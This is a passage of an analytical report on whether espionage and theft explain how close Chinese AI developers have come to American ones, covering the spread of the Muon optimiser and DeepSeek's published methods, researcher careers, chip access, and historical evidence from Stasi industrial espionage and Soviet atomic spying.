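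For a company short of chips, halving the computation would be like doubling its cluster, but the true gain is probably smaller. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared such methods with a carefully tuned AdamW and found a speed-up of 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

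In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a new problem that Muon caused at larger sizes. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, some attention scores, which determine how much the model takes each earlier token into account, rose above 1,000. Scores that high can destabilize training. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each part of the attention mechanism and scales down the weights that produce it if it exceeds 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error.

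Muon went from a post on X to a trillion-parameter Chinese model in nine months. No step required a secret, but Moonshot had to find and fix several faults that the public code did not address. It also had some luck with American software. *Dion3* (2026) points out that earlier versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's Megatron-LM, both free, happened to store a model's data in a way that suited Muon.

Other Chinese developers also adopted Muon, including Zhipu AI for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek for V4, released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan's work and Moonshot's, and uses ten rounds of the formula instead of five, with different coefficients in the last two for precision. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip because its attention design already kept the scores under control. By September, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek was applying Muon separately to each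 part of the attention mechanism, a refinement that also worked in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek's first model with Muon came out fourteen months after Moonshot's paper, so a competitor can take more than a year to put even a published method with working code into a product.

American developers have since adopted the method. Nvidia added Muon to its training software and tested it on Kimi K2, using 256 GPUs. Nvidia reported that Muon slowed the main training calculation by only about 2%. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with the AdamW optimiser on two of Nvidia's model designs, the larger with 72 billion parameters, and found that Muon consistently performed as well or better.

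Muon is a favourable example because its whole history is public. Jordan developed it outside the leading laboratories and joined OpenAI afterwards. If he had invented it at OpenAI, it might well have stayed a trade secret, and outsiders could not now tell whether or how it reached China. The leading American companies publish much less about their training methods than they did in 2017, so papers probably contain a smaller share of the newest ideas now.

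### Where DeepSeek's methods came from

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, did more than any others to convince Americans that China was catching up. DeepSeek described both in papers that cite their sources. The table covers the main components and is based on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the works it cites.

| Component | What it does | Origin |
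|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | Google, 2017 |
| Rotary position embedding | Records the order of tokens | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | Published research, much of it from Google |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | Meta researchers, 2024; adapted by DeepSeek |
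| 8-bit training | Does much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers | Earlier published work; DeepSeek was first to prove it on a model this large |
| Multi-head latent attention | Reduces the memory needed to write long texts | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Balancing by bias | Spreads work evenly among the experts | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| DualPipe | Lets chips calculate while they exchange data | DeepSeek, 2024, partly from published work |
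| Group relative policy optimisation | Trains reasoning by trial and error | DeepSeek, 2024, from a method OpenAI published in 2017 |

Several of DeepSeek's own contributions save memory or computation. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token as it generates text. With DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, it stores one short list per token and reconstructs both sets from that list. DeepSeek reported that V2, the first model with this design, needed 93.3% less memory for this storage than its predecessor.

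V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, because a router sends each token to 8 of 256 small networks inside the model, called experts. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers had usually trained the router with a penalty for imbalance, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, it lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

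DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which, because of American export rules, exchange data with one another more slowly than the H100s sold in the United States. Mixture-of-experts models exchange a lot of data, so DeepSeek used DualPipe to schedule the work so that chips keep calculating during the exchanges. American laboratories also try to hide these delays, but they had less need of a solution tailored to the H800, so DualPipe is unlikely to have been stolen. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) traces part of it to a published technique for splitting up the training calculation. The review also notes a later finding that DualPipe didn't need to feed in data from both ends, which was one of its main features. Outsiders could make this improvement only because DeepSeek had published the design.

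R1 started from V3's base model. To train it, DeepSeek had the model write a group of answers to the same question and gave each a reward r, for example for reaching the right result. It then calculated each answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The older OpenAI method needs a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. DeepSeek's version uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

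DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 that long chains of reasoning greatly improved a model's results. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but competitors then knew that the approach was worth the money. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

A company that had used stolen methods would not cite them, so these papers are not a complete defence. But other developers have tested the published methods and adopted some of them, which they could not do if the descriptions were false or left out essential steps. The papers reveal much less about training data. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse tokens" but does not list their sources. Its citations can therefore explain its methods but cannot settle a dispute over distillation, which concerns data.

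### What an open-weight release teaches

An open-weight release comes with a file that specifies the model's exact design, including the number of layers and the size of each part. Engineers can also train another model on its full output probabilities, a method called distillation, but they do not get a record of failed experiments.

Kimi K2 illustrates how a developer can learn from another's release. Moonshot kept V3's 61 layers and its latent attention, then changed other settings after running its own experiments:

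- It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, still using 8 at a time. For a given level of error, its tests indicated that V3's ratio needs about 1.15 times as much training computation.
- It halved the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another, from 128 to 64. In its tests, doubling the heads cut the error by only about 1%, but added 83% to the computation for running the model on very long texts.

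Moonshot started from V3, a proven design, and so avoided much of the search for a workable one. This transfer was from one Chinese company to another, so it does not count as diffusion from the United States.

Two or three years ago, the most useful open models were American. DeepSeek's first language model, from January 2024, largely followed the design of Meta's Llama, and a year later DeepSeek used Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for its smaller reasoning models. DeepSeek still borrows some ideas from American releases. Its V4 model includes an "attention sink", which lets an attention head ignore all earlier tokens when none is relevant, and DeepSeek credits OpenAI's 2025 work as a source.

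American developers were also borrowing from Chinese research well before DeepSeek became famous. Jianlin Su, the second author of Moonshot's Muon paper, led the invention of rotary position embedding while working in Shenzhen. Meta built the technique into Llama, so some of what Chinese developers later took from Llama had originated in China.

### What DeepSeek's authors learned abroad

Moonshot could use Jordan's code because its engineers knew enough to repair it. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tried to establish where DeepSeek's researchers had acquired such skills. They took the 223 authors of the company's first five papers and looked up each one's past institutions in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found affiliations for 201 people:

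- 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations;
- 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation at some point;
- 49 had an American affiliation at some point, and 31 of those had it for just one year.

The 49 had a median of 565 citations, against 249 for the whole group, so American training probably contributed more than a headcount suggests. But that training was overwhelmingly academic or medical. The list of American institutions links one researcher to Google and one to Intel, but none to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A year at an American university can teach someone to do good research, but it would rarely expose them to a leading AI company's training methods.

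OpenAlex infers careers from publications and can merge people who share a name, a serious risk with Chinese names in Roman letters. It gives DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, a career that moves back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his businesses in China. It also lists current American affiliations for fifteen of the authors, including one at a children's hospital in Boston. Such mistakes make foreign experience look more common than it was. OpenAlex also misses people who studied or worked abroad without publishing, which makes foreign experience look less common.

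Some Chinese AI researchers have also gained American knowledge without leaving China, by training with an American company there. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing has trained them since 1998. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did his doctorate jointly with the laboratory.

In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update for the Hoover Institution that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2% a year earlier. Eighty had some American affiliation. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

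Zegart and Johnston treat these returns as evidence that the United States fails to keep the people it trains. The sample can't support that conclusion on its own, because it consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company and leaves out researchers who stayed at Google or OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

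The wider field has nevertheless shifted towards China. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 59% of researchers with leading papers at the NeurIPS conference worked in the United States in 2019 and 11% in China. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%. Much of that growth came from Chinese employers hiring researchers trained at Chinese universities, which involves no technology transfer.

### Chips, rented computing and model access

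Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s, the same chip DeepSeek used for V3. Neither company's paper gives the history of each chip, but developers in China could lawfully buy H800s until late 2023.

Lawful sales of stronger chips resumed slowly after January 2026, when the United States began considering individual applications to export the H200. By July it had licensed more Chinese buyers, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were negligible. Buyers also needed permission from Beijing, which wants them to use Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August.

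Sales then rose sharply before stopping. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason.

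At $25,000 to $50,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 50,000 to 100,000 chips, or 25 to 50 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Licensed sales in one quarter may have supplied about as much hardware as smuggling did over many months. But these chips can't have contributed much to the Chinese models now on the market. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before the first reported deliveries, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The purchases will matter more for models released in 2027.

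Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. An engineer in Beijing can send a program and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. American export rules have mainly controlled where chips go, so renting them abroad has often been lawful when importing them was not. James writes that the H200 licences allow ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each but require them to keep most of the chips outside mainland China. For training a model, a chip abroad is nearly as useful as one at home, except that a foreign government can order the data centre to cut off the customer.

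Estimates of China's computing capacity that count only chips inside the country miss the capacity that Chinese developers rent abroad. There is no established public figure for how much they rent, so it is unclear how much rented chips contribute to the strength of particular models.

Access to American models is the most limited of the lawful purchases. OpenAI has blocked developers in China since July 2024, and Anthropic does not sell to them either. Chinese developers can freely download American open-weight models, but these now trail China's own.

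### Research done in China

Some of China's progress is its own work rather than transfer, though the two can be hard to separate. One of V4's new components is an example. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced residual connections, which carry a signal past each layer of a network so that it does not fade. Google's engineers used them in the transformer. ByteDance later widened the single path into several parallel ones, mixed by a matrix, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable in networks with many layers.

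DeepSeek's solution was to require that the mixing matrix have no negative entries and that each row and column add up to 1. This lets mixing redistribute the signal among the paths but never amplify it, however many layers the model has. The idea passed through an American company's laboratory in China, an American company in California and two Chinese companies, and each of them published it. Calling the result a transfer from the United States would leave out most of the people who did the work.

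V4's attention design is more clearly DeepSeek's own. It merges the stored information about neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and part of the model then uses only the most relevant ones. On a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens. DeepSeek still judged the model to be three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

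Domestic research has had less effect on hardware. DeepSeek tested V4's method for overlapping calculation and communication on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and reported that the method ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. But the code it published was for Nvidia's chips.

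## What past espionage did for the countries that practised it

Researchers can measure what espionage achieved more easily once the state that practised it has collapsed and its archives have opened. East Germany took technology from Western companies for decades, and the Soviet Union stole the design of the American atomic bomb. Researchers' estimates of what each country gained are still rough.

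### East Germany's informants

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept an electronic record of the scientific and technical material that its informants in the West sent home. The record covers 1968 to 1989 and lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry.

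State companies could place orders with the Stasi. According to the working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena applied in November 1986 for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered material on it in 1988. Stasi evaluators tagged each item with keywords before passing it on. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries where they fitted, so an item tagged "optoelectronics" and "chemistry" counted towards both electronics and chemicals. This linked 151,627 items to industries, and about two-thirds of them concerned computers, office machines and electronics.

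The economists then needed a measure of each industry's technology. They used total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of capital and labour:

A = Y / (K^α L^(1−α)),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and α is capital's share of output, often about a third. If two factories have equal capital and staff but one produces more, its A is higher, and better technology is a likely reason.

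Their main equation relates spying to later changes in the gap between the two countries:

Δg = ρs + ηp − θg + industry effect + year effect.

In this equation, g is the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP in one industry, and Δg is its change over the next three years. The variable s is the number of stolen items received over the previous three years, per million euros of the industry's output. The variable p is the difference between the two countries' patent applications, also relative to output, and is a proxy for ordinary research. The θ term allows for the tendency of industries that are far behind to catch up anyway. A negative ρ means that the gap narrowed more after a larger inflow of stolen items.

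### Separating cause from coincidence

A simple correlation could understate or overstate the benefit of spying. Informants may have found more to steal where West German companies were advancing fastest, which would hide the benefit. The Stasi may also have concentrated on industries that East Germany was about to improve anyway, which would exaggerate it.

To deal with this, the economists looked for changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had not chosen. They predicted each industry's later inflow of information from the positions of informants who were already active in 1970. Most informants had specialised careers, so the Stasi could not easily move them when its priorities changed. A separate test used informants who stopped supplying information, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs.

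The working paper also included a placebo test using 18 developed countries that had no access to the stolen material. If the Stasi's inflow of that material merely reflected trends in West German industry, it should also predict how these countries' productivity changed relative to West Germany's. The gap did not narrow significantly in any of them. The paper also found that the spying raised productivity growth in East Germany but had no clear effect in West Germany, as one would expect if the material was helping its recipients.

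Spying probably raised East German productivity, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimates ρ at −0.052 without the informant-based corrections. If spying had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong only about 1% of the time. The two corrections give larger effects, −0.072 and −0.120, but with only 16 industries, chance could produce each of them about 15% of the time. The effect is also less certain over intervals of one or five years, and it is indistinguishable from zero when stolen items are counted per worker instead of relative to output.

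### What East Germany gained

An increase of one standard deviation in the inflow (about 1.4 more items per million euros of output) reduced the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022). Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 35% would have been about 30%.

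The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the same result as a productivity level about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 working paper implied a ratio only about 6% lower, although its estimate for a single standard deviation was almost the same. The national total therefore seems to depend heavily on how the simulation adds up the effects over two decades.

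Even at the smaller total, the benefits of spying would far exceed its cost. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Those figures may leave out much of the cost of staff, but the estimated benefits ran to billions.

Most of the items contributed little. Stasi evaluators graded about 40% of them and rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable". In the working paper, each "very valuable" item had more than seventy times the effect of an average one. The grades were an unreliable guide, since items in the next grade down showed no clear benefit and some "low value" items did. Still, the number of documents stolen is evidently a poor measure of what a country gains from them.

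The benefit also depended on how advanced the recipient already was. An item's estimated effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases where East German industry was closest to West Germany's level as in the quarter where it was furthest behind. Engineers who are far behind may not know how to use a missing detail that would help those who nearly understand the technology.

East Germany's electronics sector received by far the most stolen material, with 100,000 items from the Stasi, but still fell further behind West Germany's. The working paper estimates that West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and that without espionage the 1989 figure would have been 6.6.

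### The effect on East Germany's own research

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. By the working paper's estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information meant about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, roughly half the East German average. Part of the difference may be because patents require something new, which a company copying a West German machine didn't have, even if its engineers worked hard on the copy. But the finding also fits the simpler explanation that managers spent less on research when they could order results from the Stasi.

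The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files for years before the economists did, considers the programme a failure. Gudrais reports in *The Seductions of Snooping* that Macrakis concluded East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation. Macrakis also wrote that a country relying on "pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader". *Out of Sight* (2008) also questions the Stasi's reputation, using the career of one of its most capable technology spies.

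Macrakis nevertheless welcomed the economists' study and said it had quantified what she had found in the files, Georgia Tech reports. Her verdict is harsher mainly because she asked whether spying could put East Germany ahead, while the economists asked whether it left the country better off than it would have been without spying. Meyersson himself called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a way to become a world leader, in a *Science* article that OODA Loop quotes.

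East Germany managed to copy a Western computer, but it never mass-produced the 1-megabit memory chip that Carl Zeiss Jena ordered. Its engineers had reverse-engineered IBM's 360 computer, and by 1973 Robotron in Dresden was building 80 to 100 computers a year. For the chip, the Stasi obtained samples and manufacturing information, and East Germany presented its own samples in 1988. Mass production required a factory to repeat hundreds of delicate steps almost perfectly, using equipment that Western embargoes made hard to buy.

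### What atomic espionage saved the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. The bomb the Soviet Union exploded on August 29, 1949 was largely a copy of the American one. Soviet physicists had also learned from earlier spy reports that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

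In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that spies had advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the intelligence saved one to two years and suggests that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. In September 1951 they successfully tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. That supports an estimate of about two years, although building the copy presumably helped with the second bomb.

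Even this may overstate the value of the bomb's design, because the project's speed depended heavily on the supply of nuclear material. The Soviet Union had little uranium in 1945. Its teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly thought this find alone saved about a year. The first large plutonium reactor started up in June 1948, only fourteen months before the test. Even if the design had arrived a year later, the plutonium might not have been ready much before the design was.

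Soviet workers had to mine the uranium, make extremely pure graphite, run the reactor and separate the plutonium. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the project employed 330,000 to 460,000 people. The stolen reports could not prevent every fault, and in early 1949 corrosion forced a long shutdown of the new reactor.

Secrecy also reduced the reports' value. Kurchatov could show them to very few colleagues, and Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the project, feared that they contained deliberate errors. Soviet physicists therefore repeated many American measurements, often without knowing that the answers already existed. The reports helped them avoid some dead ends, but they still did much of the research themselves.

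### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge covers both what people cannot explain and what they have never thought to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Someone who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't teach another person to ride by sending written instructions.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. He found that no laboratory succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though some laboratories with such contact still failed. The length of one wire was important, but some successful builders had not realised this.

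That detail could have gone into a manual once somebody noticed it. Other skills, such as recognising from small signs that a machine is about to fail, are harder to transfer because they depend on practice. In a large company, some knowledge is also divided among teams. One team knows how its part behaves and another knows what happens when the parts are combined, so a thief who recruits one engineer gets only a fraction of that knowledge.

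### Why complex weapons resist copying

The political scientists Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that this kind of knowledge matters much more in weapons now than it did a century ago. They say that copying is cheaper and faster than inventing only if the copier can acquire the necessary industrial base fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more complex.

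A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Software has grown even more, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Stolen drawings show the finished design but not most of the problems engineers solved to reach it.

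Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within a few years. China had access to global suppliers and to data that hackers stole from American aircraft programmes, yet its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli judge that the J-20 was still inferior. A Belfer Center policy brief (2015) also found that China struggled to turn even lawfully obtained foreign data into a competitive advantage.

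The article criticises earlier work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had argued that closer ties between military and commercial technology could make some of it "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), and Gilli and Gilli replied.

China might have needed twenty years without the stolen data, so the twelve-year delay does not show how much the data helped. The F-22 took more than two decades from the first plans to service, so the J-20 was not obviously slow. The comparison is also out of date. China has since replaced the J-20's Russian engines with its own, built more than 200 of the aircraft and flown prototypes of newer designs, so complexity seems to have delayed China more than it stopped it.

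### How far the cases carry over to AI

Of all the parts of AI technology, these cases apply least to model weights, because weights can be copied perfectly and a recipient with enough chips can use them at once. The Soviet Union would have been in a similar position if Fuchs had been able to send it finished bombs. Stealing weights could therefore close a gap in ability overnight, at least until the next model came out.

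Code and internal documents can also be copied perfectly, but their usefulness depends on the systems around them. Gilli and Gilli note that some scholars expect software to spread easily because it needs little capital or industry. They answer that software causes most of the delays in modern weapons because it has to work with everything else. Both points apply to an AI company's files. A short training script may run anywhere, while a system for managing thousands of chips depends on the machines it was written for. This difference is partly why experts disagreed about the value of Linwei Ding's files.

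The historical cases apply best to chip factories. East Germany failed to mass-produce a memory chip from samples and documents. CXMT, the Chinese company that used Samsung's recipe, succeeded because it also had experienced Korean engineers and foreign equipment, and even then it took seven years.

China's skilled AI developers already work close to the American level, and in East Germany stolen information was most productive in industries that were similarly close to the leader. A Chinese laboratory could probably use a rival's unpublished training method within weeks. But researchers that capable would also find many of the same methods themselves or read about them in papers, so each theft saves them less time.

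East German engineers had fewer lawful alternatives to spying than Chinese developers have. The embargo helped to keep East Germany's imports, relative to output, at about an eighth of West Germany's. Yet the working paper found no sign that spying helped more in the industries that were most cut off from trade. Access to lawful sources may therefore reduce the value of theft less than one might expect, although evidence about imported goods is only a rough guide to the effect of the papers and open models that Chinese developers can use.

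Old cases are poor guides to how long a stolen AI secret stays useful. The bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1945 was just as good in 1949. East German industry could take three years to benefit from a stolen process because many processes changed slowly. AI methods change much faster, so a recipient would have to keep stealing. East Germany's electronics industry did so for two decades and still lost ground because its own engineers and factories could not keep up.

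The fall in East German patenting is the finding least supported by evidence from Chinese AI so far. If companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have received stolen material, it has not visibly replaced their own research, which they still publish. Unlike East Germany's state companies, they compete with one another for customers, so a company that only copied would soon fall behind the others.

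## Does theft explain how close China has come?

Some American politicians treat theft as a main reason why Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. After a seven-month investigation of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Their chairmen wrote that Beijing is "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The extraction the committees describe is distillation, not the copying of secret files. Their report has a classified annex, which may contain other evidence.

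Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, are more cautious. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they warn that stolen techniques and design know-how "could compress years of AI progress" for a rival, but they do not say that this has happened, and they decline to estimate the effect of any particular theft. They credit DeepSeek's results at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation.

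Other explanations attribute less of China's progress to theft. Interconnects credited Moonshot's engineering, while Zegart and Johnston emphasised Chinese talent. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic mentions distillation but also accepts that its own research spreads to competitors. China's commerce ministry denies that theft played any part.

None of them gives a figure for theft's share of the catch-up, and the large sums that politicians quote measure what owners lose, not what recipients gain. In 2017 an American commission on intellectual property put the annual cost of theft, by all thieves and across all industries, at $225 billion to $600 billion. Most of that came from an earlier estimate that trade-secret theft costs 1% to 3% of national output, which was based on comparisons with other hidden activities such as corruption and tax evasion. The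 East German estimate is still the closest to a measured share, but it is for a whole economy in another era.

### Five conditions

For theft to drive catch-up, five things must be true:

1. People take a lot of valuable AI technology from American and allied companies.
2. It reaches a capable developer in China.
3. That developer can use it.
4. The developer could not have got the same thing lawfully at about the same time.
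5. It shortens the slowest part of the developer's work.

All five conditions have to hold for the same item. A hundred thefts that each meet only four may add almost nothing, because even an excellent design doesn't help if it never leaves the thief's laptop or arrives a month after a paper describing it is published.

### What was taken and who received it

People have taken a lot of material. Linwei Ding uploaded about 14,000 pages, Peter Kim kept more than 500 Broadcom files, and prosecutors accuse Weibao Wang of taking the entire source code of Apple's self-driving project. But these cases concern chips, data centres and cars, and no public case involves someone taking training methods, training data or weights from a leading AI laboratory for China.

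One argument that theft matters more is that an important secret can be very small. Experts in the RAND study said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The Samsung recipe left the company on 12 handwritten pages. The thefts that matter most for AI models might therefore involve no files and would not appear among the known cases.

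In the documented cases, the material seldom reached a strong developer. Ding's start-up had two full-time employees. Kim took his files to a start-up that was designing a chip. Only CXMT went on to use what it received in mass production. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, which make the best-known Chinese models, are not recipients in any of the insider cases described earlier.

A state could pass stolen material to a company without the company's name coming up in court. The Stasi supplied East German companies directly, and China's Ministry of State Security could do the same for an AI company, whose engineers might receive a helpful suggestion without knowing where it came from. There is no public evidence of such a channel to a Chinese model developer.

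### Using it, or finding it elsewhere

Moonshot's work on Muon suggests that the leading Chinese laboratories could use methods developed elsewhere, but the companies most capable of using stolen methods also tend to have the least need for them.

How much Chinese labs need stolen secrets depends on how long those secrets stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's "shelf life" as the time it remains more valuable to its holder than to everyone else. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or someone else discovers it, which they think can take anywhere from weeks to years. The methods behind DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were often not secret from the company, which cited published work or invented the technique itself. Google had also published part of what Ding copied.

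Lawful sources may explain less of China's progress over the next few years than they have so far. American companies now publish less about training and don't release some of their models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which its staff use heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A Chinese company can't buy access to such a model or distil it through false accounts. As more of the best work stays inside laboratories, a successful theft gives the recipient more that it could not have obtained another way.

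### Speeding up the slowest part

Stolen material may save no time, even if it is useful and unpublished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 18 months to design the network for a new data centre and 30 months to obtain the chips, and does both at once. Stolen designs that cut the network work to 6 months would not let it start training models there any sooner, because it would still have to wait 30 months for the chips.

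| How the work is arranged | Time without the theft | Time with the theft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks start together | 30 months | 30 months | None |
| Chip supply starts when the design is finished | 18 + 30 = 48 months | 6 + 30 = 36 months | 12 months |

When the tasks run in parallel, the theft doesn't shorten the project because the company still has to wait for its chips. Its network engineers finish two years before the chips arrive instead of one. If the chips took only 12 months to arrive, the same theft would shorten the parallel project from 18 months to 12.

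In real projects, some steps can proceed in parallel and others have to wait. A company can order chips while it designs a network, but it can't test the finished network until some of the chips arrive. To judge how much a theft helped, an analyst therefore needs to know what was holding the recipient back, which indictments rarely cover.

In memory chips, the obstacle was probably the manufacturing process. CXMT could buy equipment, but it also had to know how to use it across some 600 steps, so a proven recipe could save years. In AI models, China's main shortage is computing capacity. Ding's files might have helped a company get more out of the chips it had, but not get more chips.

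Those who think theft matters more have two answers. A competent spy service would try to steal what its country most needs to make progress. Better methods can also make up for a lack of chips, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights "force multipliers."

Their figures give a rough idea of the size of this second effect. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. The computation that leading developers put into training was growing about fivefold a year. Together, that makes effective computation grow about 15 times a year. If a stolen method makes training *f* times as efficient, it is worth about

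12 × ln *f* / ln 15 months

of progress at the leaders' pace. A method that saves enough computation to make training 10% more efficient is worth about two weeks, and one that doubles efficiency is worth about three months. To account for six months of catch-up, stolen methods would have to provide a fourfold gain that the recipient would not have found in the meantime. These growth rates are averages from earlier years and may not hold now, but the calculation suggests that a single clever trick is not enough. It would take several large ones, or a steady supply.

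### The thefts nobody has seen

The obvious objection is that this argument relies on cases in which the thief was caught. Professionals working for an intelligence service would presumably do better than Ding, so these cases are weak evidence of how much undetected thieves steal.

AI companies probably miss some security breaches. Google began investigating Ding's investor presentation after an outsider's tip. In April 2026 Anthropic also needed an outside tip to learn that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access to one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Nobody has linked the contractors to China, and they were able to use the models but didn't obtain the weights.

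Companies may also keep quiet about thefts they discover. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal OpenAI forum and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker had no tie to a foreign government and told neither the public nor the FBI. The New York Times reported the theft in July 2024.

So there have almost certainly been more thefts than the known cases. But more cases like Ding's would not change the picture much, because most of the known thefts failed for reasons other than detection, such as reaching a weak recipient. The objection holds only if the undetected thefts were also more useful. If such thefts were large and continuous, they should have left traces in at least some of the places outsiders can look.

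If a company publishes a copy of someone else's model weights, even after further training, the weights usually stay measurably close to the original. The copy may also keep the original's unusual abilities. In 2024 a group that included Stanford students released an image-reading model as their own work. The Chinese developers of another model, MiniCPM, noticed that it could read ancient characters from bamboo strips. The developers had collected the training data for this themselves and had never released it. The students apologised and withdrew the model. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a suspicious similarity between the weights of a Huawei model and those of an Alibaba model, but Huawei denied copying.

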